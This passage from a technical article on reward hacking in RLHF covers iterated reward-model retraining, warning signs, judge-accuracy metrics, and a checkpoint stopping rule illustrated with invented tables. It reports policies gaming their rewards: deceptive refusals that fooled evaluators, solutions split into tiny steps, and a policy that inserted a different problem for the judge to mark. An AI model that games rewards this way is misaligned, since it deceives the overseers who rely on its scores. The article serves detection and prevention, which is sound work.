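Adv-RM can't find errors that both reward models make, because its attacker searches for responses on which the two disagree. Most of its developers work at Nvidia, but their experiments used 8-billion-parameter policies and were much smaller than a production run.

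Another approach trains the judge alongside the policy throughout training. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) reports that larger judges consistently learned better rewards, and that some tasks needed a judge much larger than the policy. On a task based on research grants, results fluctuated during training, but the policy repeatedly recovered.

### Retraining on the policy's latest responses

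An attacker may find exploits that the real policy would never have used. Iterated RLHF avoids this by periodically retraining the reward model on the current policy's own responses. Gao and colleagues only calculated the effect of this retraining, but Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

The experiments used a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator that supplied the labels. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts and trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. Most versions were repeated with eight random seeds.

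In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point in every version that restarted the policy from its original weights each round. The gap between proxy and gold reward also narrowed. But the gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

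Gao and colleagues' formula predicts shrinking gains. Its bonus for k rounds grows with log k, so the second round adds 0.69β, the third 0.41β and the fourth 0.29β at a given distance. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last policy, but Wolf and colleagues found that this was the worst way to start a round. A policy that had overoptimised in an early round rarely recovered, and average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from a mixture of the previous policy and that policy's starting point improved results steadily, but the most damaged runs still didn't recover.

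Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Part of that advantage comes from having four times as much data by the last round. Fresh data must also matter, because training on only the latest comparisons, which kept the dataset the same size, still did much better than a single round. Averaging the successive reward models' scores added little at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, averaging the scores or taking their minimum came close to training on all the data.

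Wolf and colleagues trace the method to Bai and colleagues, who used it at Anthropic in 2022 because reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, where they had little data. Bai's team also restarted the policy in each round.

New labels help only if the labellers can see what is wrong. In this experiment the gold evaluator was right by definition. If people approve of a persuasive but false answer, each round trains the next reward model to score it highly. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

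### Warning signs and false alarms

The clearest warning during training is a proxy reward that keeps rising while scores from an evaluator in another model family level off. This can be a false alarm if the second evaluator is too noisy to detect small gains or already gives most responses its top score. The absence of this warning is also only weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the reward, because deceptive refusals fooled both the gold evaluator and GPT-4.1.

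Wolf and colleagues put proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. At high KL, the two distributions moved apart in every round, even when their averages were close. As well as the two averages, a developer should therefore check the responses with the highest proxy reward and those the second evaluator scored lowest.

When she has correct answers for some prompts, she can track the judge's accuracy on the policy's current responses. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. The coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

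MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP right answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects FN right answers and TN wrong ones. The table's figures are invented, and each row covers 1,000 responses.

| Situation | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 450 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Policy fools the judge | 800 | 0 | 180 | 20 | 82% | 0.29 |
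| Policy improves, judge unchanged | 855 | 95 | 10 | 40 | 90% | 0.45 |

In the second row, the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers, up from 20%, but its accuracy hardly falls because most answers are now right. MCC falls sharply enough to show the problem, but it also falls in the third row, where the judge still accepts 20% of wrong answers and nothing has gone wrong. The share of wrong answers accepted distinguishes the two cases. Even that share can rise without the judge getting worse, because a better policy's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

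Sudden uniformity is easy to measure, for example as the share of responses with the same first sentence. It was a clear warning sign in the run that ended with one phrase making up 94% of responses. But responses can also become more alike because the policy has learned a format requested in the prompts.

Length can drift in either direction. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained policies on rewards for individual steps of a maths solution. Some policies split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raised the share of steps marked correct. Under a different reward formula, policies put the whole solution into a single step. In another run, the policy added a different problem to its response and the judge marked that one instead, so the policy received full reward while its test accuracy was close to zero.

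Longer responses may also be better. Bukharin and colleagues trained policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best result and found that many responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. In their test with a gold evaluator, at most 3% of these responses had both an above-average proxy score and a very low gold score. A change in style is therefore a reason to read some responses before stopping the run.

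Disagreement between reward models works better as an alarm than as a constant penalty. In the same experiments, its correlation with gold reward was only −0.05 on the starting policy's responses but −0.70 on the attacker's. Small differences in disagreement were uninformative, but large ones usually indicated bad responses.

Other alarms work without a second evaluation of each response. Mahmoud and colleagues track how much the policy's answers still depend on seeing the rubric. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train an auditor to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal representations, using examples from a policy trained to attack the reward model. They report that an auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others.

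### A stopping rule

Since every sign can mislead, the developer should decide how to combine them before the run starts. One workable rule is:

1. Fix a maximum run length or KL budget, an outside evaluator and 400 prompts that training doesn't use.
2. At each checkpoint, have the outside evaluator compare the new policy with the best one so far, showing each pair in both orders.
3. If the new policy wins at least 55% of the comparisons (half plus the margin of error), with ties counted as half, it becomes the best so far.
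4. If length or uniformity changes sharply, read 60 random responses. This gives a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that affects one response in 20.
5. Stop if two checkpoints in a row fail to become the best, or at once if the reading reveals a widespread exploit. Keep the best checkpoint, not the last.

An invented run with five checkpoints shows how the rule works. The starting policy has a proxy reward of 0.41 and a median response length of 300 tokens.

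| Step | Proxy reward | Win rate against best so far | Median length | Same first sentence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.52 | 59% | 310 | 2% | New best |
| 400 | 0.61 | 57% | 340 | 3% | New best |
| 600 | 0.69 | 56% | 460 | 3% | Read responses; new best |
| 800 | 0.76 | 51% | 470 | 8% | First miss; continue |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 43% | 390 | 41% | Second miss; stop |

At step 600 the responses suddenly become a third longer. The developer reads 60 of them and finds that the extra text consists of useful worked steps, so the alarm was false. At step 1,000 she stops and goes back to the policy from step 600. If she had chosen by proxy reward, she would have kept the last one.

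Comparing each checkpoint with the best so far catches a slow decline. If each new checkpoint won 48% of its comparisons with the previous one, no single result would look alarming. But after five such checkpoints, the policy would win only about 40% of comparisons with the last checkpoint before the decline, based on Elo ratings.

The rule can also stop too early. If a new checkpoint would truly win 55% of comparisons, it has only an even chance of reaching the threshold on 400 prompts, so two such checkpoints in a row would both miss it about a quarter of the time. With 1,600 prompts, the developer could lower the threshold to 52.5%, and two misses in a row would then be very unlikely.

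The outside evaluator may share the judge's blind spots, so before using the chosen policy, the developer should have people compare it with the starting policy without telling them which is which. Comparing it only with the last checkpoint wouldn't be enough, because both may be worse than the starting policy.
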